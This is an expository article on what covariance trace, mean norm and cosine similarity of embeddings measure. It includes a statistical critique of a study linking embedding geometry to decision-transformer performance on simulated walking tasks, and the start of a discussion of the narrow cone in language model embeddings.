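# Covariance trace, vector norms and cosine similarity as explanations of neural network behaviour

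## What covariance trace, vector length and cosine similarity measure

Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list a layer computes for an input is that input's embedding, or representation, at that layer. If the layer outputs 2,048 numbers, the embedding is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. The input can be a word, a computer program or the posture of a simulated robot.

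Researchers cannot look at the space of a network's vectors directly, so they compute numbers that summarise it. Three common ones are the covariance trace (how widely the vectors spread), the mean norm (how long they are) and the mean cosine similarity (how closely their directions agree). These take little computation and apply to almost any network. Some researchers also use them to explain why one network performs better than another. Whether they can explain this depends partly on what they measure, which we can work out with fairly elementary algebra.

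### Collecting the embeddings

A researcher runs a trained network on N inputs and saves the vector that a chosen layer produces for each one. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix with one row per input and one column per coordinate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, bases its measures of internal similarity on this matrix.

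This kind of analysis is called "post-hoc" because it is done after training, when the weights are fixed, so it doesn't affect what the network learned. Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (2025) used the term this way in *Toward Explainable Offline RL* for agents that control simulated walking bodies. They ran the best trained agent for each task for one episode of at most 1,000 time steps and, at every step, saved the output of the layer that encodes the body's state. They computed all three statistics from these vectors and averaged the results over three repetitions.

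The recipe leaves several choices open, including what counts as a row. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) averages the vectors of all the tokens in a program (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads), so each program is one row. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses single tokens and estimates each layer's mean cosine from 1,000 sampled pairs. Rows can also depend on one another. For example, a walking robot's posture at one time step closely resembles its posture at the next, so 1,000 steps provide less evidence than 1,000 unrelated inputs would. A trace or mean cosine always describes a particular network, layer and set of inputs.

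### Definitions

The embeddings are e₁ to e_N, and their mean vector is m. The length of a vector e, written ‖e‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

The covariance trace adds up the variances of all the coordinates. It equals the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean:

T = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − m‖²

The name comes from the covariance matrix, a square table with each coordinate's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal. It also equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which here are the variances along the cloud's principal axes. Dividing by N gives the population trace. Many programs instead divide by N − 1, the usual correction when estimating a population's variance from a sample, which gives the sample trace. For a thousand embeddings, the two differ by about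 0.1%.

The mean norm is the average length:

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖eᵢ‖

The mean norm is easy to confuse with the length of the mean vector, ‖m‖, which Klabunde and colleagues call "magnitude". Two vectors of length 5 that point in opposite directions have a mean norm of 5, but their mean vector has length 0.

For the cosine, it helps to split a vector into its length and its direction (the same vector rescaled to length 1), as You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, does. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the inner product of their directions: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results. Averaged over all distinct pairs, as in *The Shape of Learning* (2023), it becomes:

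C = (2 / (N(N − 1))) · Σ over pairs i < j of (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

### The three numbers constrain one another

A table with a column each for trace, norm and cosine looks like three separate measurements. It isn't quite. Multiply out the squared distance in the formula for T, use the fact that the embeddings average to m, and what remains is:

mean of ‖eᵢ‖² = T + ‖m‖²

The average squared length of a set of vectors is the covariance trace, which measures spread around the mean, plus the squared length of the mean vector. It also equals L², the square of the mean length, plus the variance of the lengths. So when the lengths vary little and the mean vector is short, the trace is close to L². For their unmodified agent on Ant, a four-legged walking task, Guiducci and colleagues report a mean length of 24.92 and a trace of 620.76. The square of 24.92 is 621.0, so here the mean length alone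 gives a close estimate of the trace.

The link to the cosine runs through distances. You gives the standard formula for the squared distance between vectors x and y at angle θ:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 ‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos θ

If both vectors have length r, this shrinks to 2r²(1 − cos θ). Over all distinct pairs, the average squared distance is exactly twice the sample trace. For embeddings of equal length r, then,

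sample trace = r² (1 − C)

and the population trace is (N − 1)/N times that, which for large N is practically the same. With the length fixed, a higher mean cosine means a lower trace, whatever the network has learned.

Four vectors in the plane, (3,4), (4,3), (5,0) and (0,5), are enough to check these relations by hand. Each has length L = 5, so the mean squared norm is 25. Their mean is (3,3), which has squared length 18, so the population trace should be 25 − 18 = 7. Direct calculation also gives 7, since each of the two coordinates has variance 3.5. The six pairs have cosines 0.96, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, with a mean of 0.627. The formula gives a sample trace of 25 × (1 − 0.627) = 9.33, and multiplying by 3/4 converts this to the population trace of 7.

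Diera and colleagues measured anisotropy, or how unevenly a model uses the directions of its embedding space, in three code models. They used two measures that they call "complementary", the mean cosine of random pairs and the length of the mean vector divided by the mean norm, ‖m‖/L. For N vectors of equal length, the square of that ratio is the mean cosine, apart from a correction of order 1/N. In their results for StarEncoder, the ratio ranges from 0.97 to 0.99 across layers, so its square ranges from 0.94 to 0.98, as do the reported cosines. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the squared ratios are 0.85 and 0.94, and the cosines are 0.84 and 0.95. The finding of strong anisotropy still holds, but the second measure adds almost no evidence for it.

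### What each statistic leaves out

The simplest way to find out what a statistic depends on is to change the vectors and compute it again. For the four vectors above:

| Change | Population trace | Mean norm | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 0.627 |
| Rotate all four by the same angle | 7 | 5 | 0.627 |
| Subtract the mean (3,3) | 7 | 2.30 | −0.246 |
| Double every vector | 28 | 10 | 0.627 |
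| Double the first coordinate only | 17.5 | 7.69 | 0.608 |

Klabunde and colleagues give the general rules behind these rows. Rotations preserve distances and angles, adding a constant vector preserves only distances, uniform scaling preserves only angles, and a general invertible linear map preserves neither. The last row is a problem for explaining behaviour with these measures, because a following linear layer can undo the stretch and leave every output of the network the same.

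Doubling every vector quadruples the covariance trace, but the doubled vectors carry the same information as the originals. It is therefore hard to accept Guiducci and colleagues' interpretation of the trace as a measure of "how much total information is captured". A trace can be interpreted only by comparison with a reference value, such as the trace of the same layer before training.

The trace doesn't depend on the cloud's shape either. A cloud whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues 5 and 5 is round, and one with eigenvalues 10 and 0 is a line, but both have a trace of 10. Telling them apart requires a statistic that compares the eigenvalues with each other. *The Shape of Learning* uses the largest eigenvalue's share of the total, which is 0.5 for the round cloud and 1 for the line. (Effective rank, an estimate of how many directions a set of vectors really uses, serves a similar purpose.)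 The four example vectors have eigenvalues 6.5 and 0.5, so they lie close to a line, which can't be determined from their trace of 7 alone.

The trace also adds together variance from quite different sources, so two models could have the same trace but very different proportions from each source. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, split the total variance of embeddings in 14 language models into three parts that sum exactly to the whole. The largest part, 79 to 91 percent of the variance in all but one model, came from differences in context among embeddings that precede the same next token. Differences between broad categories of token made up only 4 to 12 percent, again with one exception.

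The mean cosine, by contrast, does not depend on length. As You points out, it therefore cannot distinguish a long vector from a short one pointing the same way, even where length reflects how informative a word is or how confident a model is. It does depend heavily on where the origin lies. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) tested it on two-dimensional point clouds centred on the origin, with a variance of 1 in one coordinate and 1, 3 or 75 in the other. All three clouds scored as perfectly even, although the last is close to a line. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) summarises the result by saying that the mean cosine approaches 1 when the data's mean is far from the origin and is 0 when that mean is zero, regardless of the distribution's shape.

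The mean cosine between pairs of vectors can be zero even when no two of them are orthogonal. If half of a large set of vectors are at (1,0) and the other half at (−1,0), every pair has a cosine of +1 or −1, and these average to almost zero.

In image classifiers near the end of training, the average embeddings of K classes tend to settle into a symmetric arrangement in which every pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1). If language model embeddings have an average cosine near that value after the overall mean is subtracted, this is not evidence of the same arrangement, because centring alone can produce it. Centred vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. That squared length equals the sum of the squared norms plus the inner products of all the ordered pairs, so the inner products must cancel the squared norms. If the norms are equal, the average cosine is therefore −1/(K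 − 1) for any configuration. Abrahao calls this an "accounting identity" and withdraws evidence from an earlier version of the same work because of it. (The centred example vectors average −0.246 rather than −1/3 because their lengths differ.) The spread of the individual cosines around their average is more useful to check, because in the symmetric arrangement they are all equal.

### The baseline for random directions

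Cosines need a baseline, because the range from −1 to 1 is a poor guide to which values are surprising. In a plane, two random directions are equally likely to form any angle. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that in d dimensions, the density of the angle θ is proportional to (sin θ)^(d − 2). For large d, this is close to zero everywhere except around 90 degrees. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that if one of the vectors is the north pole, nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator.

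*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) derives how much the cosine similarity between random vectors varies. If the coordinates of two d-dimensional vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product is a sum of d terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so its standard deviation is √d. Each vector's length is close to √d, so the cosine, which is the inner product divided by both lengths, has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. That is 0.058 for d = 300 and 0.022 for d = 2048. The paper tests the formula on 10,000 random pairs of 300-dimensional word vectors after whitening (a linear change of coordinates that gives every direction the same variance and removes all correlations). The variance of the cosines was 1/309.7, close to the predicted 1/300.

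Many real networks are far from random by this measure. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compared the average cosines between vectors in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with the cosines between random vectors drawn evenly from all directions. The transformers' averages were well beyond the range likely by chance.

The standard deviation of 0.022 applies to the cosine of a single pair, so it is the wrong benchmark for an average over many pairs or for the most similar pair. With 1,000 independent random directions in 2,048 dimensions there are 499,500 pairs, and the standard deviation of their mean cosine is about 0.00003. Even a mean of 0.01 would therefore be very strong evidence against random directions. The most similar pair would have a cosine of about 0.1 by chance alone, according to limit laws that Cai and colleagues prove,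 and that is more than four standard deviations from zero for a single pair. A researcher who searches through all the pairs and reports the best match needs to compare it with this 0.1.

Comparing a cosine with those between random directions can also make it look more unusual than it is. Embeddings that are centred but not whitened have more variance in some directions than in others. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the variance of the cosines then tends to exceed 1/d, the value for random directions. A cosine that would be unusually large among evenly spread vectors may be ordinary among vectors that vary mostly along fifty directions.

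The trace and the mean norm have no such universal baseline, since both change with scale. Random vectors whose coordinates have variance 1 have a trace of about d and lengths close to √d. For d = 2,048, the trace is about 2,048 and the lengths are about 45. So pure noise also gives a trace near the squared norm.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of model that researchers often conflate. Descriptive models summarise data compactly, predictive models forecast new observations, and explanatory models are used to test hypotheses about causes. For embeddings, "this network's mean cosine is 0.03" is a descriptive claim, "networks with a lower mean cosine score higher" is a predictive one, and "this network scores higher because its embeddings are more orthogonal" is an explanatory one. All three claims can be based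 on the same data, but they need very different evidence.

A description needs a stated formula, layer and sample, a measure of how much the number varies from run to run, and a baseline. An untrained network with the same architecture is a good candidate for the baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because their analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with entirely random weights. Across 300 film reviews, some of the model's internal directions correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5 percent threshold. Correcting for multiple tests removes that artifact. A harder problem, according to the paper,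 is an effect that is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

Testing a prediction requires networks that weren't used to find the relationship. The statistic can predict behaviour without causing it. Shmueli shows that a simpler, wrong model can sometimes predict better than the correct one, because its estimates can be less noisy, and the reduction in noise can outweigh the error from the model being wrong.

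If a third factor drives two quantities, one may still predict the other but doesn't explain it. Diera and colleagues compared embeddings of programs in eleven languages with embeddings of English problem descriptions to see which programming language a model places closest to English. But the average Python solution in their data had about 280 characters and the average Rust solution about 1,700, and in Qwen2.5-Coder the rank correlation between code length and similarity to English was as high as 0.96. Length would therefore predict similarity very well, but the raw cosines gave almost no evidence about meaning, so the team restricted its comparison to programs of 200 to 800 characters.

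Controls of this kind rule out one rival explanation at a time. Deliberately changing the internal quantity gives stronger evidence, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that causal claims about a network's internals require it. The paper sorts claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next, and applies it to a model that refuses harmful requests. On the lowest rung, a correlation between an internal vector and refusal shows only that refusal can be read from that layer. On the next, if replacing the vector changes how often the model refuses, the vector has an effect under the conditions tested, though it need not be the only route to refusal. Claims on the top rung concern whether a particular change would have made the model refuse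 a specific prompt that it answered.

An experimenter can replace a vector directly, but can change a summary statistic such as the covariance trace only by changing the vectors, and there are many ways to do that. Doubling the four example vectors raises their trace from 7 to 28. Stretching only their first coordinate by a factor of √7, about 2.65, also raises it to 28, but changes the angles between them. If a network's behaviour changed after the stretch but not after the doubling, the trace could not be the cause.

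## Explaining decision transformers by the geometry of their state embeddings

In a study of simulated walking bodies, Guiducci and colleagues added a training loss inspired by curiosity to an existing type of agent and found that the agent usually scored somewhat higher. They used all three statistics to argue that the geometry of the agent's embeddings explains the improvement. They published enough of their numbers for readers to check the argument with simple arithmetic.

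### The agent and the curiosity loss

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward, called the return. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of recorded attempts. *Decision Transformer* (2021) treats this as a problem similar to predicting the next word of a text. A transformer reads a sequence of states, actions and the return still to be earned at each step, and predicts the next action. At test time, the researcher sets a high return as the target, and the network predicts the actions that went with such returns in the recordings.

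A decision transformer has trouble combining the good parts of different recordings. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) gives an example of two recordings that pass through the same state halfway, after which one goes well and the other badly. An agent that has followed the bad recording to the shared state should switch to the good one there. But its history matches the bad recording, so a network trained to continue sequences tends to continue that one.

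Their Elastic Decision Transformer (EDT) can drop part of its history. At each step it compares histories of different lengths, up to 20 steps, and estimates the highest return that follows each one in the recordings. It then predicts an action from the history with the highest estimate. Ordinary regression would estimate the average return, so Wu and colleagues use an asymmetric loss. If u is the actual return minus the estimate, the loss is 0.99u² when u is positive and 0.01u² when u is negative. The loss is therefore 99 times as large for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate towards the maximum.

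The curiosity loss comes from random network distillation, which uses two extra networks. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs, and its error tends to be small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones. An agent that can explore receives this error as a bonus reward, which encourages it to seek unfamiliar states.

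An offline agent can't explore, so Guiducci, Dimitri and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Intrinsic Motivation in Elastic Decision Transformers*, added the error to the training loss instead:

L = L_EDT + ‖f_pred(x) − f_target(x)‖²

The second term has no weighting factor, and its gradient changes the layers that compute x as well as the predictor. In the SIL (state input loss) variant, x is the embedding of the body's state, so the loss acts directly on the layer that computes it. In TIL (transformer input loss), x is the transformer's output, and the loss affects the state embeddings only through the transformer. The term "curiosity" fits the loss's origin better than its effect here, because training makes the error smaller in both variants, whereas a curious agent would look for states where the error is large.

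### The claim

The agents control four simulated bodies from the benchmark D4RL: Ant (four legs), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (one leg) and Walker2d (two legs). Each body has two sets of recordings. The "medium" set has about a million steps from a partly trained agent, which, according to Wu and colleagues, reaches about a third of expert performance. The "medium-replay" set comes from that agent's training, including its poor early attempts.

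For each body, dataset and type of agent (unmodified, SIL or TIL), Guiducci and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds and tested each for three rounds of 100 episodes. They rescaled the scores so that random actions earn 0 and a reference player earns 100. They then ran the best network, saved its state embeddings, and computed the covariance trace, mean norm and mean cosine. Finally, they correlated these with the scores and listed what they describe as the strongest correlation for each body on the medium data:

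| Body | Statistic | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Covariance trace | −0.907 |
| HalfCheetah | Covariance trace | +0.850 |
| Hopper | Mean cosine | +0.658 |
| Walker2d | Mean cosine | −0.950 |

In their interpretation, Ant does better with less spread-out embeddings, HalfCheetah with more "representational capacity", Hopper with more similar embeddings and Walker2d with more orthogonal ones. They conclude that the curiosity loss acts as a "representational prior" that gives the embeddings the geometry each body's task requires, and compare this to how brains regulate their own activity.

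There are good reasons to take the idea seriously. The SIL loss acts directly on the measured layer, so we should expect the geometry there to change. An extra loss can plausibly improve an agent by changing which features of a state its first layer emphasises. The differing signs don't rule this out, since a one-legged hopper and a four-legged walker may well need different geometries. If the claim held up, it would also let people choose a training loss for a new robot by measuring a few hundred vectors.

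### Correlations from three points

Each of those correlations comes from three points, one per type of agent. Walker2d has the strongest of the four, and these are its data:

| Agent | Score | Covariance trace | Mean norm | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified EDT | 68.50 | 608.42 | 24.78 | 0.0811 |
| SIL | 69.44 | 523.33 | 23.33 | 0.0825 |
| TIL | 73.50 | 568.98 | 24.14 | 0.0731 |

The correlation can be computed from each column's deviations from its average, which are −1.98, −1.04 and 3.02 for the scores and 0.0022, 0.0036 and −0.0058 for the cosines. The products of matching deviations sum to −0.02562. The squared deviations sum to 14.12 for the scores and 0.0000514 for the cosines, and the square root of the product of these two sums is 0.02695. The correlation is therefore −0.02562 / 0.02695 = −0.950, as reported.

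This is the same calculation as a cosine similarity. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of deviations, and that makes it easy to work out what chance would produce. Three deviations that sum to zero have only two degrees of freedom, so both lists are vectors in a plane. If the scores are unrelated to the statistic and vary like normally distributed noise, every angle between the two vectors is equally likely. A correlation of ±0.950 or stronger requires an angle within 18.2 degrees of a straight line. That happens with probability 18.2/90, or 0.20. In general, the two-sided p-value for three points is

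p = 1 − (2/π) · arcsin |r|

which gives 0.28 for Ant, 0.35 for HalfCheetah, 0.54 for Hopper and 0.20 for Walker2d. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, a correlation from three points must be stronger than 0.997. Noise alone exceeds 0.71 half the time.

The four results are weak both individually and together. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values from independent tests, gives an overall p-value of 0.34.

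Even that figure is generous, because there were three statistics to choose from for each body. In effect there were closer to two, since the trace and the norm almost coincide. On the medium data, the squared mean norm is always within 5 percent of the trace, for the algebraic reason given earlier. With two unrelated statistics and three points of pure noise, the stronger correlation exceeds 0.90 half the time, while the median of the four published values is 0.88.

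The selection was also wrong in one case. Recomputing every correlation from the published table shows that Ant's score correlates most strongly with the mean cosine (+0.98), not the trace (−0.91). The team suggests that a lower cosine may indicate better separation of different aspects of a state, but for Ant, higher cosines went with higher scores. One could explain that result too, and a method that can explain either sign needs strong evidence to choose between the explanations.

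### The same calculation on the other dataset

The appendix contains the same measurements for agents trained on the medium-replay data, but no correlations. These measurements provide a natural test because the networks are different but the bodies and losses are the same. The values below are recalculated from the published tables. The table omits correlations with the norm because they are within 0.05 of those with the trace.

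| Body | Trace, medium | Trace, medium-replay | Cosine, medium | Cosine, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −0.91 | +0.42 | +0.98 | −0.41 |
| HalfCheetah | +0.85 | +0.25 | −0.82 | −0.38 |
| Hopper | +0.06 | −0.99 | +0.66 | +0.97 |
| Walker2d | −0.14 | +0.80 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The trace correlation changes sign between the medium and replay data for three of the four bodies. Ant's goes from −0.91 to +0.42, so the claim that Ant benefits from compact embeddings doesn't hold on the replay data. HalfCheetah's keeps its sign but is much weaker. Hopper's trace had no relationship to the score on the medium data, but on the replay data its correlation is the strongest in the table.

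The two cosine correlations that the team highlighted fare better. Hopper's stays positive and Walker2d's stays negative. If we treat the medium data as the source of the hypothesis and the replay data as its test, the one-sided p-values are 0.08 for Hopper and 0.12 for Walker2d. That is a reason to look again with more networks, though two of four highlighted correlations would keep their signs by luck quite easily. (Three of the four did, and chance would give three or more in 5 cases out of 16.)

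On Walker2d, the cosines of the unmodified agent and TIL are 0.0811 and 0.0731, which correspond to angles of 85.3 and 85.8 degrees. The paper's claim that orthogonality is "crucial" for this body therefore needs an explanation of how half a degree could produce a five-point difference.

### How much improvement there is to explain

An explanation of why curiosity helps presupposes that it helps. A SIL or TIL agent has the highest average score in seven of the eight combinations of body and dataset, and across all 16 comparisons with the unmodified agent, the curiosity agents score higher in 12. But most of the gaps are small next to the variation between seeds:

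| Body and dataset | Unmodified EDT | Best curiosity agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 88.84 ± 3.61 | 90.49 ± 5.01 (SIL) |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.30 ± 0.14 | 42.46 ± 0.12 (SIL) |
| Hopper, medium | 57.49 ± 3.81 | 59.63 ± 2.35 (TIL) |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.50 ± 2.03 | 73.50 ± 4.29 (TIL) |
| Ant, medium-replay | 85.51 ± 5.06 | 84.02 ± 3.72 (SIL) |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 37.32 ± 2.46 | 38.60 ± 1.28 (TIL) |
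| Hopper, medium-replay | 81.56 ± 9.96 | 84.67 ± 4.80 (SIL) |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 62.25 ± 5.21 | 65.06 ± 3.81 (TIL) |

The clearest gain is on Walker2d with the medium data. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gives it a p-value of about 0.06, the lowest of the 16 comparisons, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The team writes that SIL "significantly" outperforms the unmodified agent on Hopper with replay data, but that gap is 3.11 points and the standard deviations are 9.96 and 4.80.

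The medium results may also slightly overstate the curiosity agents' performance. Guiducci and colleagues tried predictor networks with one, three and ten layers on the medium data and kept the three-layer version because it scored best. The unmodified agent had only one version, so its score couldn't be raised by choosing the luckiest of several. Three layers was already the default from the earlier paper, so the bias is probably small.

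In six of the eight combinations, the unmodified agent scored higher in the original EDT paper than the best curiosity agent did in the later study. On Walker2d with replay data, Wu and colleagues report 74.8 for the unmodified agent, while the later study reports 62.25. This gap between two teams training nominally the same agent is more than 12 points, over twice the largest gain from the curiosity loss. Curiosity may still help, since a comparison within one team's setup is fairer than one across setups. But training details that nobody set out to study can matter more than the loss whose effect the geometry is meant to explain.

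### One network measured three times

The correlations use scores averaged over five networks but embeddings from only the best one. That network may have unusual geometry, and its own score isn't the one in the table.

An analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, supports the geometric differences. The ratio of the two, F, is sometimes very large, such as 380 for HalfCheetah's trace on the medium data and 974 on the replay data. The p-value for a given F depends on the number of measurements. For three groups of three measurements, it is (1 + F/3)⁻³. This formula reproduces the published p-values of 0.011 for Ant's trace (F = 10.69), 0.009 for F = 11.25 and 0.004 for F = 15.34. With five networks per group, an F of 10.69 would have given 0.002.

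So the ANOVA almost certainly used three measurements per type of agent, and the paper describes three repetitions of the measurement on the best network. These repetitions show how much the numbers vary between episodes, but not how much they would vary if the network were retrained with a new seed, which is the variation that matters for a claim about curiosity losses. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, and a large F doesn't correct it. It is like weighing one child from each of three schools three times and concluding that the schools differ in average weight.

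### The embeddings also depend on where the agent goes

Each agent produced its own states by walking, so no two agents embedded the same inputs. This is a serious problem for the interpretation, and the EDT's simple first layer makes it possible to see exactly why. According to Wu and colleagues, the state embedding is a linear layer followed by the addition of a vector for the time step:

e_t = W s_t + b + p_t

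Here s_t is the body's state at time t, W and b are learned weights, and p_t is the learned vector for that time step. Without p_t, the covariance trace of the embeddings is the trace of WΣWᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states the agent visited. This trace depends on the encoder through W and on the agent's behaviour through Σ, so two agents with identical encoders have different traces if one swings its legs further.

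The causation could therefore run the other way, from behaviour to geometry. An agent that walks better visits different states, which change the trace and the cosine similarities, so geometry would correlate with the score. An agent that falls over early also contributes fewer states, from a narrower range of postures.

The time vectors raise another possibility. Wu and colleagues based their code on a minimal implementation of the Decision Transformer. A similar implementation, *Source code for ding.model.template.decision_transformer* from the reinforcement learning library DI-engine, stores the time vectors in a standard table from the software package PyTorch, which fills such tables with random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. The time vectors therefore have a covariance trace roughly equal to their number of coordinates before any training.

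How much this matters depends on the width of the embedding layer, which neither team lists among its hyperparameters. With 128 coordinates, as in the original *Decision Transformer*, random time vectors would contribute about 128 to traces that range from 509 to 643. With 512, the width of the curiosity networks, they would contribute about 512 and have lengths of about 22.6, compared with measured mean norms of 23.1 to 25.6. Most of the "geometry of the state embeddings" would then be random numbers from before training, if the saved vectors include the time step. Running the same measurement on an untrained network would show whether this is so, and would take minutes.

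The DI-engine code also applies layer normalisation to the embeddings before passing them to the transformer. This rescales each vector to a standard size, so doubling every embedding would barely change the agent's actions. If the EDT does the same, the mean norm can't explain its behaviour by itself.

### Compactness as a direct effect of the loss

The one fairly regular pattern in the tables is that SIL has a lower trace than the unmodified agent in seven of the eight combinations, by 10 percent on average over all eight, and a higher mean cosine in all eight. These comparisons involve separately trained networks, so they are better evidence than the ANOVA. The tables give much weaker support to the matching claim that TIL makes embeddings more orthogonal, because TIL lowers the mean cosine in four combinations and raises it in the other four.

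SIL's compactness may arise simply because shrinking the embeddings lowers the curiosity loss. The target network is a single linear layer with no bias term, so halving its input halves its output. The predictor has three layers, but its biases start at zero and it is nearly linear for small inputs. Early in training, halving the length of small embeddings therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter, whether or not the predictor has learned anything. Because the gradient reaches the embedding layer, training can reduce the loss in this way. If layer normalisation follows, the shrinkage has little effect on the rest of the network.

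Uniform shrinking can't fully explain the results, because it would leave the cosines unchanged, and all eight rose. This suggests that the spread around the mean shrank more than the mean vector did, or that the SIL agents visited less varied states. The loss might still act mostly as a penalty on the size of embeddings. A comparison with a plain size penalty, with no target or predictor network, would help test this.

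The team's later work builds on the compactness result. The abstract of *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers*, a retitled version of the study, still describes the correlations with performance as "strong". Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (2026), in *Unpacking the Role of Intrinsic Motivation in Elastic Decision Transformers*, repeat the same four correlations and add an analysis of 20,000 state embeddings. They report that SIL's embeddings have 10 percent less variance, are 5 percent shorter, and occupy 32 percent less volume, measured by their convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains them all). The variance and length results are largely one finding, because variance scales with the square of length and 0.95² is 0.90, although the paper presents all three as independent measures that confirm one another. The hull volume adds some information,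 but it depends on the most extreme points, so a single stumble by the agent can enlarge it.

The 2026 paper is more cautious about performance and calls the improvements "modest and task-specific", with overlapping standard deviations in several cases. It still proposes that compactness "likely explains" SIL's better results on some tasks, because compact representations generalise better from offline data. The results in the earlier tables don't fit this explanation well. SIL's embeddings are more compact in seven combinations, and it scores higher than the unmodified agent in five of them and lower in two. One of those two is the largest drop in the study, five points on Walker2d with replay data, where SIL's trace is 11 percent lower. SIL also scores higher in the one combination where its embeddings are slightly less compact.

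### An experiment that could test the claim

A better observational study would need no new training. The team already has five networks of each type, which makes 15 per body and dataset, each with its own score. Passing the same recorded states through all 15 encoders, with the time step held constant, would remove the differences in behaviour and in time vectors. With 15 points, a correlation needs to reach 0.51 to be significant at the 5 percent level, compared with 0.997 for three points. The team would need to choose the statistic in advance. They would also need to check that the correlation appears among networks of the same type, because a correlation across types could arise if the loss changes the geometry and the score separately.

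Five networks per type are too few for that last check, because detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80 percent probability takes about 29. Guiducci and colleagues report that training each network takes roughly an hour on a single consumer graphics card, so a larger study is feasible. It could also include effective rank, which other researchers have linked to performance in offline reinforcement learning.

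Testing the explanation requires an intervention, such as a training loss on the embeddings. *Contrastive Decision Transformers* (2023) already uses such a loss to train a return-dependent transformation of the input embeddings. To test the compactness claim, one group of agents would train without the curiosity loss but with a penalty that lowers the trace, on the fixed states, to SIL's value. Another group would train with the curiosity loss and a penalty that keeps the trace at the unmodified agent's value. If compactness is why SIL helps, the first group should gain as much as SIL does and the second should gain nothing. For Walker2d, the corresponding target would be TIL's mean cosine.

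The penalty should reach its target in more than one way, for instance by shrinking all directions equally in some networks and only the widest ones in others. That would separate the effect of the trace from the effect of how it was changed. *Demystifying The Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-Conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first analysed the training objective of a different kind of agent mathematically, to find how its learned representations affect the rewards it pursues, and then ran controlled experiments on what drives its exploration. The same approach would suit SIL. The analysis could begin with the shrinking effect, under which a larger weight on the curiosity loss should produce shorter embeddings, whether or not the agent walks any better.

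## Average cosine similarity in language model embeddings

The state embeddings of the Walker2d agents had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.08. In language models, the mean is often above 0.5 and in some layers is close to 1. At values close to 1, the embeddings of two unrelated words point in almost the same direction. Researchers describe such embeddings as lying in a "narrow cone". Many have treated the cone as a defect that limits what a model can express, and some have blamed it for specific faults in the text models generate. Later work attributed most of the cone to a few coordinates and found that removing the cone usually changes a model's performance very little.

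### How the narrow cone became an explanation

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a transformer to translate English into German and examined its matrix of word embeddings. The model used weight tying, so the same matrix turned input words into vectors and served as the unembedding matrix. The unembedding matrix scores each candidate next word by the inner product of that word's row with the final vector h. In a two-dimensional projection, the rows clustered on one side of the origin, and almost every pair had a positive cosine. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method, lay all around the origin, as did the output weights of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

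In their explanation, each training step makes the correct next word more probable by moving that word's row towards the final vector h and all the other rows away from it. Any given word is the wrong answer nearly all the time (even "is" makes up only about 1 percent of the data), so the rows of rare words all keep moving away from most final vectors and end up in the same region.

The paper proves a version of this for a word that never occurs in the training data. If some direction has a negative inner product with every final vector, the loss keeps falling as the word's row grows without limit in that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final vectors doesn't contain the origin, which the team argues is almost always true in practice. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the best row for a very rare word lies close to the best row for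 a word that never occurs.

Gao and colleagues then added a weighted penalty to the training loss, based on the average cosine between rows of the embedding matrix. Perplexity on the WikiText-2 dataset (roughly, the number of words the model's prediction is spread across) improved by 2.0 points. Translation scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, rose by 1.08 points from English to German and 0.93 from German to English. The experiment intervened on cosine similarity, but the penalty changes the whole matrix and could help for reasons unrelated to the cone.

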